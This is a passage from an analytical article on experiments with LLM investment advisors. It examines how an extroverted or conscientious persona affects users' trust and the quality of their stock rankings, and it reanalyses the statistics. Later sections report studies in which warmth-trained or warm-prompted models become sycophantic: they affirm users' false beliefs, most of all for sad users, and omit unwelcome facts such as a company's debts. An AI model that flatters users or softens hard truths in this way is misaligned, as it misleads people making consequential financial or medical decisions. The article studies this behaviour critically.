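|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Walmart | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and with four stocks the bottom of the fraction is 4 × 15 = 60, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/60, or 0.6. Rho is still positive because this participant ranked the two better stocks above the two worse ones, despite getting the order within each pair wrong.

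Squaring the differences gives large errors more weight. If the participant had swapped only Coca-Cola and Amazon, the best and the worst, the sum would have been 9 + 9 = 18 and rho would have fallen to −0.8. A complete reversal gives −1. Someone who ranked the stocks at random would score 0 on average, so 0 is the baseline for reading the results.

With only four stocks, rho is also a coarse measure of one person's ranking. It moves in steps of 0.2, and the smallest mistake, swapping two stocks that are adjacent in both the expert's and the participant's rankings, lowers it by one step. The drop is the same at the top of the list as at the bottom, although an investor who buys just one stock only cares about the top.

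### The questionnaire

After ranking the stocks, participants rated the advisor on seven statements, each on a seven-point scale. Three of these covered emotional trust, trust in competence, and willingness to use the advisor as an aid. The other four, which the slides by Takayanagi and colleagues list, covered:

- Perceived personalisation, or whether the advisor understood what the participant needed.
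- Perceived usefulness, or whether it made "good suggestions".
- Satisfaction with the advisor as a whole.
- Information provision, or whether it supplied financial knowledge.

The questionnaire item closest to measuring the quality of the advice is "good suggestions." Participants could not check that quality because they never saw the expert's ranking.

### How well the advisors found out what investors wanted

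Takayanagi and colleagues checked by hand how many of an investor's three preferences each advisor had captured. They also had human financial experts do the same elicitation task for comparison. The poster gives the share of preferences that each got right.

| Investor profile | Human experts | LLM advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Conservative income | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Risk-taking value | 0.89 | 0.53 |
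| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The LLM advisors did about as well as the experts with two of the investors but far worse with the third, who was a risk-taker. On average, they captured about 1.6 of that investor's three preferences, which Takayanagi and colleagues describe as near random.

Some of the errors began with the participants. One said they preferred non-cyclical stocks but later showed interest in the "consumer discretionary" sector, which is cyclical by definition because it covers things people stop buying when money is tight, such as new cars and holidays. Another liked companies with high growth potential but chose value stocks when asked about investment style.

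The model made errors of its own, mostly by assuming what users wanted without asking. In one example from the slides, a user wants aggressive growth and is happy to take risks, but the advisor steers them towards conservative companies that pay dividends because the user had earlier mentioned "stable companies" or investing for the long term. In another, a user wavers between growth and value, and the model chooses growth without checking with them.

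The risk-taking value investor could plausibly lead to both kinds of error. People often associate value investing with caution, so a profile that combines it with a taste for risk sounds contradictory even when the participant describes it correctly. "Undervalued companies with long-term potential" can also sound a lot like growth investing. A model that resolves apparent contradictions by choosing the more common combination will misidentify this investor's preferences.

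Participants' confusion does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The human experts also worked with people who were following a story and did not know the terms, yet they scored 0.89 on this profile, with almost no drop. They presumably noticed when two answers conflicted and asked again, as FINRA expects brokers to do. Takayanagi and colleagues list detecting contradictions as a problem for future work.

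### Personalisation helped, except when it was wrong

The next table gives the average rho for each advisor, both for everyone and separately for successful and failed elicitation. Elicitation counted as successful if the advisor captured at least half of the preferences (two or more of the three), so a "successful" profile could still contain a mistake.

| Advisor | All participants | After successful elicitation | After failed elicitation |
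|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.110 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.310 | 0.481 | −0.228 |
| Extroverted | 0.122 | 0.243 | −0.286 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 0.365 | −0.025 |

Participants who used the baseline advisor ranked the stocks only slightly better than chance. They had information about every company and could ask the model questions, but the model did not relate each company to the investor, and most participants evidently could not do this reliably by themselves.

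The personalised advisor raised the average by 0.2, equivalent to correcting the order of one neighbouring pair in a single ranking. When elicitation succeeded, the average reached 0.481, well short of matching the expert's ranking but clearly better than guessing.

When elicitation failed, participants had a negative rho, meaning that their rankings tended towards the reverse of the expert's. They did worse than people whose advisor had ignored their preferences. For example, if the profile recorded the opposite of all three of Jason's preferences, he would appear to want growth stocks, no dividends and cyclical companies. Amazon would then match perfectly and Coca-Cola not at all, and a participant who trusted the advisor completely would rank the stocks in the reverse of the expert's order.

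Part of the drop may come from participants who misread the investor's story. They would have given the advisor misleading answers and might also have ranked the stocks badly whatever it told them. Takayanagi and colleagues did not assign people to successful or failed elicitation, so the gap between 0.481 and −0.228 reflects both the harm from a wrong profile and the difficulties of the people likely to end up with one.

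Participants hardly noticed the benefit of personalisation. They rated the personalised advisor significantly higher on only one of the seven statements, the one about information provision. They did not rate it significantly higher for understanding their needs, although it was the only advisor that used them. Similarly, Takayanagi and colleagues report that in an earlier trial of the *FinPersona* prototype with 20 people, personalisation led to more accurate decisions but not necessarily to greater satisfaction.

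### Rankings with the extroverted and conscientious advisors

Participants ranked the stocks closer to the expert's order after talking to the conscientious advisor, with an average rho of 0.26 against 0.122 for the extroverted one. The gap of about 0.14 is smaller than the smallest possible change in one participant's rho. A gap of this size would result if seven in ten participants put one more neighbouring pair in the right order with the conscientious advisor and the other three did equally well with both.

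Users of the conscientious advisor ranked stocks better than users of the extroverted one, both when elicitation had succeeded and when it had failed. The extroverted advisor's overall average of 0.122 combines 0.243 for successful elicitation and −0.286 for failed elicitation, which implies that it succeeded in roughly 77% of cases. The same calculation gives about 73% for the conscientious advisor and 76% for the personalised one. The extroverted advisor's worse results therefore do not seem to come from failing more often to find out what investors wanted. Its users made worse rankings even when it had a mostly correct profile, which suggests that the problem lay in the later conversations about the stocks.

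The plain personalised advisor, which had no personality prompt, did better than either, at 0.310, though the comparison is loose because its participants were different. Still, it suggests that the conscientious profile may not have improved decisions. The extroverted profile may instead have removed most of the benefit of personalisation, since its 0.122 is almost the same as the baseline's 0.110.

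### Ratings of the two personalities

Participants' opinions of the two advisors did not match the quality of their rankings. Takayanagi and colleagues compared the ratings with a Wilcoxon test. Each participant rated both advisors, so the test ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size, without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the advisor's personality had no effect on ratings.

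| Rating (1 to 7) | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use | 5.462 | 4.885 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.577 | 5.269 | 0.179 |
| Emotional trust | 5.154 | 5.038 | 0.600 |
| Emotional trust, after successful elicitation | 5.235 | 4.706 | 0.034 |

The clearest difference was in intention to use the advisor, which participants rated more than half a point higher for the extroverted one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one in 200 such experiments. The gap in satisfaction was about half as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one in five.

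Across all participants, emotional trust was almost the same for both advisors. Among those whose preferences the advisor had captured, the extroverted advisor scored about half a point higher. Most of this gap came from lower ratings for the conscientious advisor, which averaged 4.706 in this group compared with 5.038 across all participants, while the extroverted advisor's ratings were nearly the same in both. It is odd that participants trusted the conscientious advisor less when it had captured their preferences. Perhaps a reserved and anxious advisor is more discouraging when it discusses what the investor wants, but the ratings can't show whether that is the reason.

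Participants rated both advisors favorably, with all of these averages above 4, the middle of the scale. On average, they were fairly willing to use the conscientious advisor and somewhat more willing to use the extroverted one.

The poster converts two of the gaps into percentages and reports that participants were 11.88% more likely to use the extroverted advisor. That figure comes from the ratio of the two average ratings, so it does not mean that 11.88% more people would use that advisor. Participants never had to choose one advisor to keep. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If the same seven answers ran from 0 to 6, the averages would be 4.462 and 3.885, and the extroverted advisor's lead would be about 15%.

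### What Takayanagi and colleagues conclude

Takayanagi and colleagues write in their abstract that "users appear insensitive to the quality of advice being given", and that the relationship between quality and users' opinions can even be inverse. As evidence of the inverse relationship, they report that users preferred the extroverted advisor to the conscientious one, with greater satisfaction and emotional trust, even though it gave worse advice. Their evidence for insensitivity also includes the first sub-study, in which personalisation improved users' decisions but most of the ratings did not reflect the improvement.

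Takayanagi and colleagues are blunter in their slides and poster, where they state that users cannot tell good advice from bad and that "trust is driven by personality, not accuracy". They regard this as a risk in any field where mistakes have serious consequences, because people may trust an LLM advisor for the wrong reasons. They still call LLMs promising for finding out what investors want, though not yet reliable for every type of investor. They leave open how to help users recognise bad advice.

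## How firm that experiment's result is

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people made worse decisions after talking to the extroverted advisor, and that they trusted it more. The first conclusion may well be true, but the experiment was much too small to establish it. People were more willing to use the extroverted advisor, but the evidence that they trusted it more is much less clear.

### The gap in decision quality could be chance

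Participants' rankings had an average rho of 0.260 after they talked to the conscientious advisor and 0.122 after they talked to the extroverted one. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test of this difference. They compare each advisor with the baseline, and successful with failed elicitation, but mark none of the averages for all participants as significantly better than the baseline. Even the plain personalised advisor's lead over the baseline (0.310 against 0.110) was significant only when they excluded participants whose preferences it had failed to capture.

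The published numbers allow a rough test. The calculations below are not in the paper and use only its averages and participant numbers.

There are 24 ways to rank four stocks. If people choose among them at random, rho averages 0 and has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of

1/√(4 − 1) = 0.577

That is a lot of noise in one person's score. Averaging over 31 people removes much of it. The standard error of the gap between two such averages, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

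0.577 × √(2/31) = 0.147

The observed gap of 0.138 is smaller than that. If the two advisors were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with the extroverted advisor being slightly better or the conscientious one being much better.

This test assumes that real rankings vary as much as random ones. They might vary less, since people who read the same story and discuss the same companies should agree somewhat. But the gap would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.28, less than half that of random rankings. The difference between successful and failed elicitation would by itself give the extroverted advisor's scores a standard deviation of about 0.22, so people would have to be nearly unanimous within the successful group and within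 the failed group.

The test also assumes that a participant's scores with the two advisors are unrelated. If people who rank well with one advisor tend to rank well with the other, comparing each person with themselves removes some of the noise. The correlation between the two scores would have to be about 0.77 to make the gap significant. That seems unlikely, because participants drew a new investor profile before meeting the second advisor, and each profile had its own four stocks.

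How many people would settle the question? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.138 at the usual 5% level, an experiment needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.577² / 0.138² ≈ 275

people who each try both advisors. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With about 31 people, the chance of detecting such a gap was only about 16%.

The figure of 275 depends on the same assumptions. With a correlation of 0.3 between a person's two scores, about 190 people would be enough, while an experiment that gave each person only one advisor would need about 550. Ranking more stocks would make rho less noisy, so with ten stocks about 92 people would be enough if the true gap stayed the same. However, participants and advisors exchanged about 18 turns per stock, so ten stocks would make the sessions very long.

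Takayanagi and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 29 people. But that calculation was for the questionnaire ratings, and a sample large enough for ratings can be far too small for rankings.

In their slides, Takayanagi and colleagues say the conscientious advisor "consistently" led to better rankings, because it came out ahead both when elicitation succeeded and when it failed. This adds little evidence, since the two comparisons split up the same participants and the failures amount to only seven or eight people per advisor. If the advisors were equally good, the conscientious one would still come out ahead in both comparisons about a quarter of the time.

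The previous comparison between the extroverted advisor and the plain personalised one is uncertain for the same reason. They differ by 0.188, or about 1.3 standard errors, which is only weak evidence that the extroverted profile cancelled the benefit of personalisation.

The extroverted advisor may still be harmful. The experiment's best estimate of the gap is still 0.138, and the true gap could be three times as large.

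### Willingness to use the advisor is the firmest result

The ratings come from fewer people than Takayanagi and colleagues report. They write that 31 participants remained in the personality comparison after they removed invalid data, but the printed averages only fit 26. An average of whole-number ratings must equal a whole number divided by the number of raters. For example, the conscientious advisor's 5.038 for emotional trust is 131/26, and no whole number divided by 31 rounds to it. The averages for successful elicitation fit 17 raters (4.706 is 80/17). The paper's text does not explain the missing five participants, and 26 is below the 29 required by its sample-size calculation.

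There is also the problem of multiple comparisons. A 5% threshold means that a test of a difference that doesn't exist will still come out significant one time in twenty. With seven independent ratings and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 7 = 0.007

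Intention to use the advisor passes the corrected threshold, with a p-value of 0.005 across all raters. None of the other six ratings comes close to passing. Emotional trust had a p-value of 0.034 among the 17 people whose preferences both advisors had captured, which fails the corrected threshold.

Takayanagi and colleagues tested all seven ratings twice, once for all 26 participants and once for the 17. Correcting for all 14 tests would lower the threshold to 0.0036 (0.05 divided by 14), which intention to use would miss. That correction is probably too strict, since the 17 are among the 26 and the two sets of tests largely repeat each other. Still, the study's best result passes the looser threshold by a modest margin.

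The result for emotional trust looks even weaker given the averages for the nine people outside the group of 17. The paper does not report these averages, but subtracting the group's totals from the totals for all 26 people and dividing by nine gives them.

| Emotional trust (1 to 7) | Raters | Extroverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advisors captured the preferences | 17 | 5.24 | 4.71 |
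| At least one advisor did not | 9 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| Everyone | 26 | 5.15 | 5.04 |

The other nine users trusted the conscientious advisor more, by two-thirds of a point. Perhaps users find a careful manner reassuring when the conversation is going badly and a little cold when it is going well. With only nine people, though, the difference is at least as likely to be noise. Either way, the finding that users trusted the extroverted advisor more depends on leaving out a third of them. The result for intention to use does not, because both groups rated the extroverted advisor higher on that question (5.59 against 4.94 among the 17, and 5.22 against 4.78 among the nine).

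The evidence that users were more satisfied with the extroverted advisor is even weaker. Takayanagi and colleagues make this claim in their abstract, and their poster reports a difference of 5.88% without a p-value. The p-value was 0.179 for all raters and 0.244 for the 17.

The paper's most striking claim, that users may prefer the advisor that gives worse advice, requires that users both prefer that advisor and make worse decisions with it. The experiment supports a preference for using the extroverted advisor, but it can't show that this advisor's users made worse decisions. A better test would check whether the people who ranked worse with the extroverted advisor were also the ones who liked it more, which can't be determined from two sets of averages.

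The broader claim that users are insensitive to the quality of advice has a similar weakness. With 26 or 29 participants, a real difference in ratings may not reach significance. Participants also got no feedback on their rankings, so they had little basis for judging the advice.

### How the design could have affected the results

More participants would fix the noise but would leave some problems of design. Most of these have a reasonable excuse.

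The two profiles differed on all five traits, so low conscientiousness could explain the worse rankings, and high agreeableness could explain why people wanted to use the advisor. Traits with opposing effects could also have hidden one that matters. Takayanagi and colleagues call their two profiles an initial investigation and point out that testing every combination on people would be impractical. That is fair, since 31 participants would have meant about one for each of the 32 combinations. They also had financial professionals check that text from both advisors sounded professional and fitted the intended personality.

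The lack of a neutral advisor for the same people to try is harder to excuse. Without one, we can't tell whether the extroverted manner attracted users or the conscientious manner put them off. A third round with a neutral advisor would have lengthened a session that already took about an hour, but it would have been more useful than some of the questionnaire.

The neutral version isn't necessarily halfway between the other two, either. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people an extroverted, a conscientious and a neutral assistant, all built on GPT-4.1. Each person used a different assistant for each of three tasks, then rated their trust in it and their willingness to delegate to it.

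| Task | Extroverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Choosing a smartphone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking a claim about a detox diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

Each assistant scored highest on one task. Choosing a phone is perhaps the task most like choosing a stock, since both involve comparing a few products, and the neutral assistant scored about a point higher on it than both personalities. An experiment that tested only the two personalities would have missed this. Each average comes from only eight or nine people, so the exact order deserves little weight, but the variation between tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.037).

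*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a similarly surprising result from a study of 407 people. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued against experts' advice on the budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. The version with no warmth and no tailoring to the user's background was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth (greetings, praise and emojis) made it less persuasive. If this applied to investment advice, an extroverted and a conscientious advisor might both have less influence than a plain one.

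Role-play probably makes differences in decision quality look smaller. A participant who misreads the investor's story may rank the stocks badly with either advisor, which adds noise and dilutes the advisor's effect, good or bad. The profiles also differed in difficulty. Every version of the advisor captured the smallest share of preferences (48% to 60%) from the risk-taking investor, so someone who played that investor with one advisor and an easier investor with the other was partly comparing investors. Takayanagi and colleagues spread the profiles evenly across the advisors, so the difference in difficulty doesn't favour either one, but it still adds noise.

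Role-play may distort the ratings too. Participants rated the statement "The advisor understands my needs", but the needs were those of a fictional person such as Jason Matthews. Both personalities averaged 5.500 on this statement. Someone worried about their own savings might notice a misunderstanding much sooner and rate the advisor lower for it.

The case for role-play is still strong, because without assigned investors there would have been no expert ranking to score against. Greubel and colleagues instead offered choices with one objectively better option, but with that design the advisor doesn't have to find out what the investor wants.

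(Role-play also provided the comparison with human experts, which rests on very few conversations. Only three participants per profile talked to the expert, so the expert's score of 0.89 for the risk-taking investor means eight preferences out of nine.)

Participants earned the same £10 an hour however they ranked the stocks. With nothing to lose, they may have paid less attention to a company's debts and more to whether the advisor was pleasant, which would exaggerate the effect of personality. Or they may have clicked through the ranking without much thought, which would hide the effect. Stated intentions are also weak evidence of what people will do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people made donation decisions with real money at stake. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but donations did not differ between those who had talked to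 an AI, another person or nobody. The AI and human advisors suggested almost the same amounts, about £37 and £36 on average, so their advice gave people little reason to donate differently. Still, the study shows that people can prefer an advisor without this changing what they do with their money.

In defence of the flat fee, it applied equally to both advisors, and a bonus for matching the expert might have led participants to guess the scoring rule instead of thinking about what the investor would want.

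The recruits came from universities, had to be interested in finance and had to speak fluent English. Such people are probably better than average at questioning what an advisor tells them, so the experiment may understate the harm that a careless advisor does to beginners. It may also overstate how willing the public is to use an AI advisor, since Opinium found that younger people already use AI more for investment information. Requiring an interest in investing does make sense for a product aimed at people who want to invest.

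The trust questions are a weaker point. Takayanagi and colleagues measured each kind of trust with a single statement, so one participant's odd reading of "content about relying on" goes straight into the result. Researchers usually average several statements because their individual errors partly cancel. If a single statement has a reliability of 0.5 (half of the variation in answers reflects real differences and half is error), the average of *k* equally good statements has a reliability of

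0.5*k* / (1 + 0.5(*k* − 1))

which is 0.8 for four statements. Random error of this kind makes real differences harder to detect, so the experiment could have missed a genuine effect on emotional trust. It does not favour either advisor. The statements came from earlier studies, and participants had to complete the questionnaire twice after long conversations, so there was a good reason to keep it short.

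Participants talked to Llama 3.1 8B between 24 October and 7 November 2024. A small model is more likely to lose track of the user's preferences or get facts wrong while it plays a character. If playing the extroverted character caused more of these mistakes, that would widen the gap in decision quality. A current model would probably make fewer of them, which could shrink the effect on users' rankings. It might also play an outgoing character more convincingly, which could increase the effect on users' willingness to use the advisor. Every advisor used the same model, so differences between models did not affect the comparison. Llama's weights are public, so anyone can run the same model again, which is often impossible with a commercial chatbot after its owner retires it.

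### Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or reanalysis, although Takayanagi and colleagues have shared their prompts, investor stories and analysis scripts. Several newer experiments overlap with theirs.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) is the most similar large experiment. In it, 240 people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI adapted its style to the participant's personality. Participants noticed the adaptation, but it had no reliable effect on their rankings and no detectable effect on any of seven ratings, including two of trust. The smallest p-value for the ratings was 0.47 after a Holm correction, which is less likely than a Bonferroni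 correction to miss real effects.

Tailoring the arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, without changing the recommendation or the evidence, did increase the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%. Ratings of the AI again hardly changed. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier reviews that warn against treating self-reported trust as a stand-in for changed decisions, and their own result illustrates why.

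This is some evidence against the advisor's manner having a large effect on stock rankings, but it doesn't contradict the 2025 experiment. Rahman and colleagues chose stocks for which every ranking was defensible, so they could measure whether people moved towards the AI's view but not whether they decided better. They also matched the advisor's style to the user. If everybody likes an outgoing advisor, matching will please outgoing participants and disappoint reserved ones, and the average may not change.

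A master's thesis, *Impact of LLM Introversion and Extraversion on User Choice Closure* (Chang, 2025), used a more relevant manipulation, but its sample was no larger. Chang trained a Llama 3 model of the same size to be either introverted or extroverted and had 32 people use it to divide money among investment funds. The extroverted version made them more willing to try high-risk assets, while the introverted one steered them towards moderate risk. That fits the worry about outgoing advisors, although a riskier portfolio is only a worse decision if it doesn't suit the investor.

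Work outside finance suggests that averages may conceal disagreement among users. *Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026) found that conscientious AI coding assistants produced more consistent trust, while extroverted ones divided users. Takayanagi and colleagues reported that the extroverted financial advisor led by about half a point in average intention to use, which could mean that everyone liked it slightly more or that a few people liked it much more.

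## How personality changes the content of the advice

An instruction about an AI advisor's manner can change its advice as well as its tone. For example, a user might like the shares of a company whose sales rose by 20% last year, and wrongly believe that a company can't cut its dividend. The company has to repay a £500 million loan next year but holds only £200 million in cash. An outgoing advisor and a careful one might give this user very different advice.

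| What can change | Outgoing advisor | Careful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts appear | "Sales grew 20% last year!" | "Sales grew 20% last year, but a £500 million loan falls due next year." |
| How heavily a risk weighs | "There's a loan to repay, but growth like this should take care of it." | "The loan is the main risk, because the company has only £200 million in cash." |
| How much doubt the advisor voices | "This company is going places." | "Sales growth may slow, and I don't know whether the company can borrow again." |
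| Whether it corrects a mistake | "A steady dividend is a lovely thing to have!" | "Companies can cut their dividends, and this one may have to." |

None of the outgoing replies contains an outright falsehood, but someone who read only those replies would not learn how large the loan is and would still believe that the dividend was safe.

A developer who asks for a friendly tone may get these changes without wanting them. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) suggests that this may happen because language models learn from human writing, and people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. A model that imitates the tone may also learn these habits.

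Park and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that simple persona prompts rarely specify how an advisor should reason, so the advice tends to be generic. Both complaints could be right, since a prompt might add nothing to an advisor's reasoning about investments and still make it leave out unwelcome facts.

### What the two investment advisors wrote

To look for such differences, Takayanagi and colleagues counted the positive, negative and uncertain words in each reply, adjusted for length, and averaged the results over all the conversations. They used a dictionary that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011, which classifies words by their meaning in financial writing. General-purpose lists work poorly for this because they may, for example, count "liability" as negative when it is a routine term in company accounts.

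The extroverted advisor used more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and more uncertain words. All three differences were significant at p < 0.01. This is much stronger evidence than the result for users' stock rankings, partly because the sample was larger. Each advisor held about 120 conversations about stocks but produced only about 30 rankings. In the exit questionnaire, 7 of 31 participants also described the extroverted advisor as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as straightforward and analytical but less confident.

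Word counts don't separate tone from content. For example, "Happy to help!" adds a positive word without describing the company, while "The company has never reported a loss" is good news but adds a negative word. The conscientious advisor's prompt also asked for high neuroticism, so the model may have used words expressing uncertainty mainly because it was following instructions.

Takayanagi and colleagues also read the conversations and judged that the extroverted advisor focused on the positive side of each investment and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious advisor gave a more balanced view. This difference matters more than the word counts, but they don't report how many drawbacks each advisor left out. Both advisors had the same fact sheet for each company, so raters who didn't know which advisor was which could still count how many of the listed drawbacks each one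 mentioned.

Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that the more balanced view may have helped participants make better-informed decisions, but neither the word counts nor the reading shows that omissions caused worse choices. To show that, a study would at least have to find that people who never heard about a company's debts ranked it higher than people who did. Even that wouldn't be enough, because users who ask about debts are more likely to hear about them and may be better at judging stocks anyway. The difference in rankings that the omissions are supposed to explain could also be due to chance.

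Personality might also change what an advisor learns about the user. The conscientious advisor captured 87% of the conservative investor's preferences, and the extroverted one captured 75%. With the risk-taking investor, the conscientious advisor captured 55% and the extroverted one 60%. Each figure comes from about ten conversations and 30 preferences, so the larger gap amounts to three or four preferences, which is too few to conclude that each advisor was better at understanding an investor like itself.

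### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues have much stronger evidence that manner can affect content, although none of it concerns finance. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes of Llama.

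The researchers checked that the models had become warmer by measuring how much more likely a reply was to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models' replies warmer.

Next, the original and warm models answered questions from four sets:

- TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge.
- TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.
- Disinfo, which tests whether a model promotes conspiracy theories.
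- MedQA, which tests medical knowledge.

The warm models made more errors on all four tasks. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for the mix of models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, so the increase was large in relative terms, about 60% on average.

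The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 percentage points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It reached 12.1 points when the user also made an emotional remark. Sadness widened the gap more than any other emotion, while admiration for the model made it slightly smaller than usual.

An investment advisor will often meet users in this state. For example, someone who has just lost money may write, "I'm sick about this, but shares always recover within a year, right?" Saying yes would be friendly but wrong, because shares sometimes take much longer to recover.

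GPT-4o judged whether each answer was right, and it agreed with two human raters about 90% and 86% of the time. A reply counted as correct if any part of it matched the right answer, however much flattery surrounded it. The tests could therefore detect factual errors, but not an advisor that mentions a company's growth and leaves out its debts.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning a model for any style can make it less accurate. To test whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models (GPT-4o, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models mostly did not get worse, with error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They also made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference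 was significant in 79% of the conditions.

Reply length doesn't explain the gap either. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for this only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. The warm models also hadn't generally become less able. They did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on a broad test of knowledge, except that the smallest model, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

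### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

Ibrahim and colleagues write in their abstract that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems inconsistent with an average of 7.43. Differences between the models explain the discrepancy. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost after warmth training, as reported in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

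| Model | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness and a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The full results cover five models and nine kinds of message, each with and without a false belief, which makes 90 combinations. The loss was 10 points or more in a little over a third of them, mostly with Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. All four losses above 20 points came from Qwen-32B, while GPT-4o, the strongest model, never lost much more than 8 points. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases.

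In an announcement for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentages with percentage points. In the worst combination, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms.

The average losses are the better guide for an advisor. They were roughly 7 points on neutral questions and 11 when the user was mistaken. The Llama-8B results are also relevant because Takayanagi and colleagues built their advisors on a model of that size. Warmth training hardly affected Llama-8B's answers to neutral questions but lowered its score by 15 points when a sad user stated a false belief. A developer who tested a friendly advisor only on neutral questions could miss the problem.

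### A warm prompt has a weaker effect

Takayanagi and colleagues used prompts without training, so the most relevant part of the warmth study is its prompt test. Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to write as if they were the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and found smaller and less consistent losses than with training.

The preprint gives detailed results for two of these models. With the warm prompt, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose 4.4 points on plain questions and hardly changed when the user stated a false belief, but it fell 3.7 points when the user was also sad. A company that knew only that its advisor's prompt asked for warmth couldn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

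Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found the same unpredictability with other models. They tested GPT-4o mini with a series of increasingly warm prompts and also with the "supportive friend" prompt. Its score on school mathematics fell at every step, from 91.5% with a plain prompt to 84.6%. On general knowledge, the "supportive friend" prompt lowered its score from 73.2% to 62.0%.

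With Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the investment advisors, that prompt raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered the medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. The mathematics score may have risen only because the plain prompt, which asked for concise answers, had stopped the model from writing out its working. The same model scored 77% when Ibrahim and colleagues had it reason step by step.

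A better-worded prompt can avoid some of the loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues wrote one that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects and told the model to correct wrong assumptions directly. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 90.4% on mathematics and got its best result on general knowledge. However, no prompt reduced sycophancy much. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o mini chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 89% of the time, and Llama did so 77% of the time. These questions covered politics, philosophy and research, where agreeing with the user is less clearly a mistake than on simple factual questions.

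### A challenge to the warmth study

Shi and colleagues also dispute the main finding about training. They say Ibrahim and colleagues should also have tested a model trained on the same kind of conversations with the replies left in their original style. When they ran this comparison on three small models, using 15,870 conversations, the neutral training did about as much harm as the warm training. Losses on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA averaged about 6 points across the three models for both. They conclude that most of the damage came from the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

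This objection is fair for small models but less convincing for large ones. All of Shi and colleagues' trained models had 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues had already seen general damage in their smallest model and never gave it the cold training. For their three larger models, the cold training remains good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors. The neutral replies may also have been worse training data, since they were ChatGPT's old answers, unedited, while GPT-4o had rewritten the cold ones.

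A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports their opponents. They trained the same three models on data that resembled the tests, using either warm replies throughout or a tone suited to each subject. Most of the damage disappeared. But on a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes when a prompt puts it under pressure, the warm versions lost 23, 9 and 13 points, while the versions with a suitable tone lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. Warmth throughout therefore made the models less honest under pressure, and an advisor needs that honesty when a client wants to hear good news.

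### What newer models do

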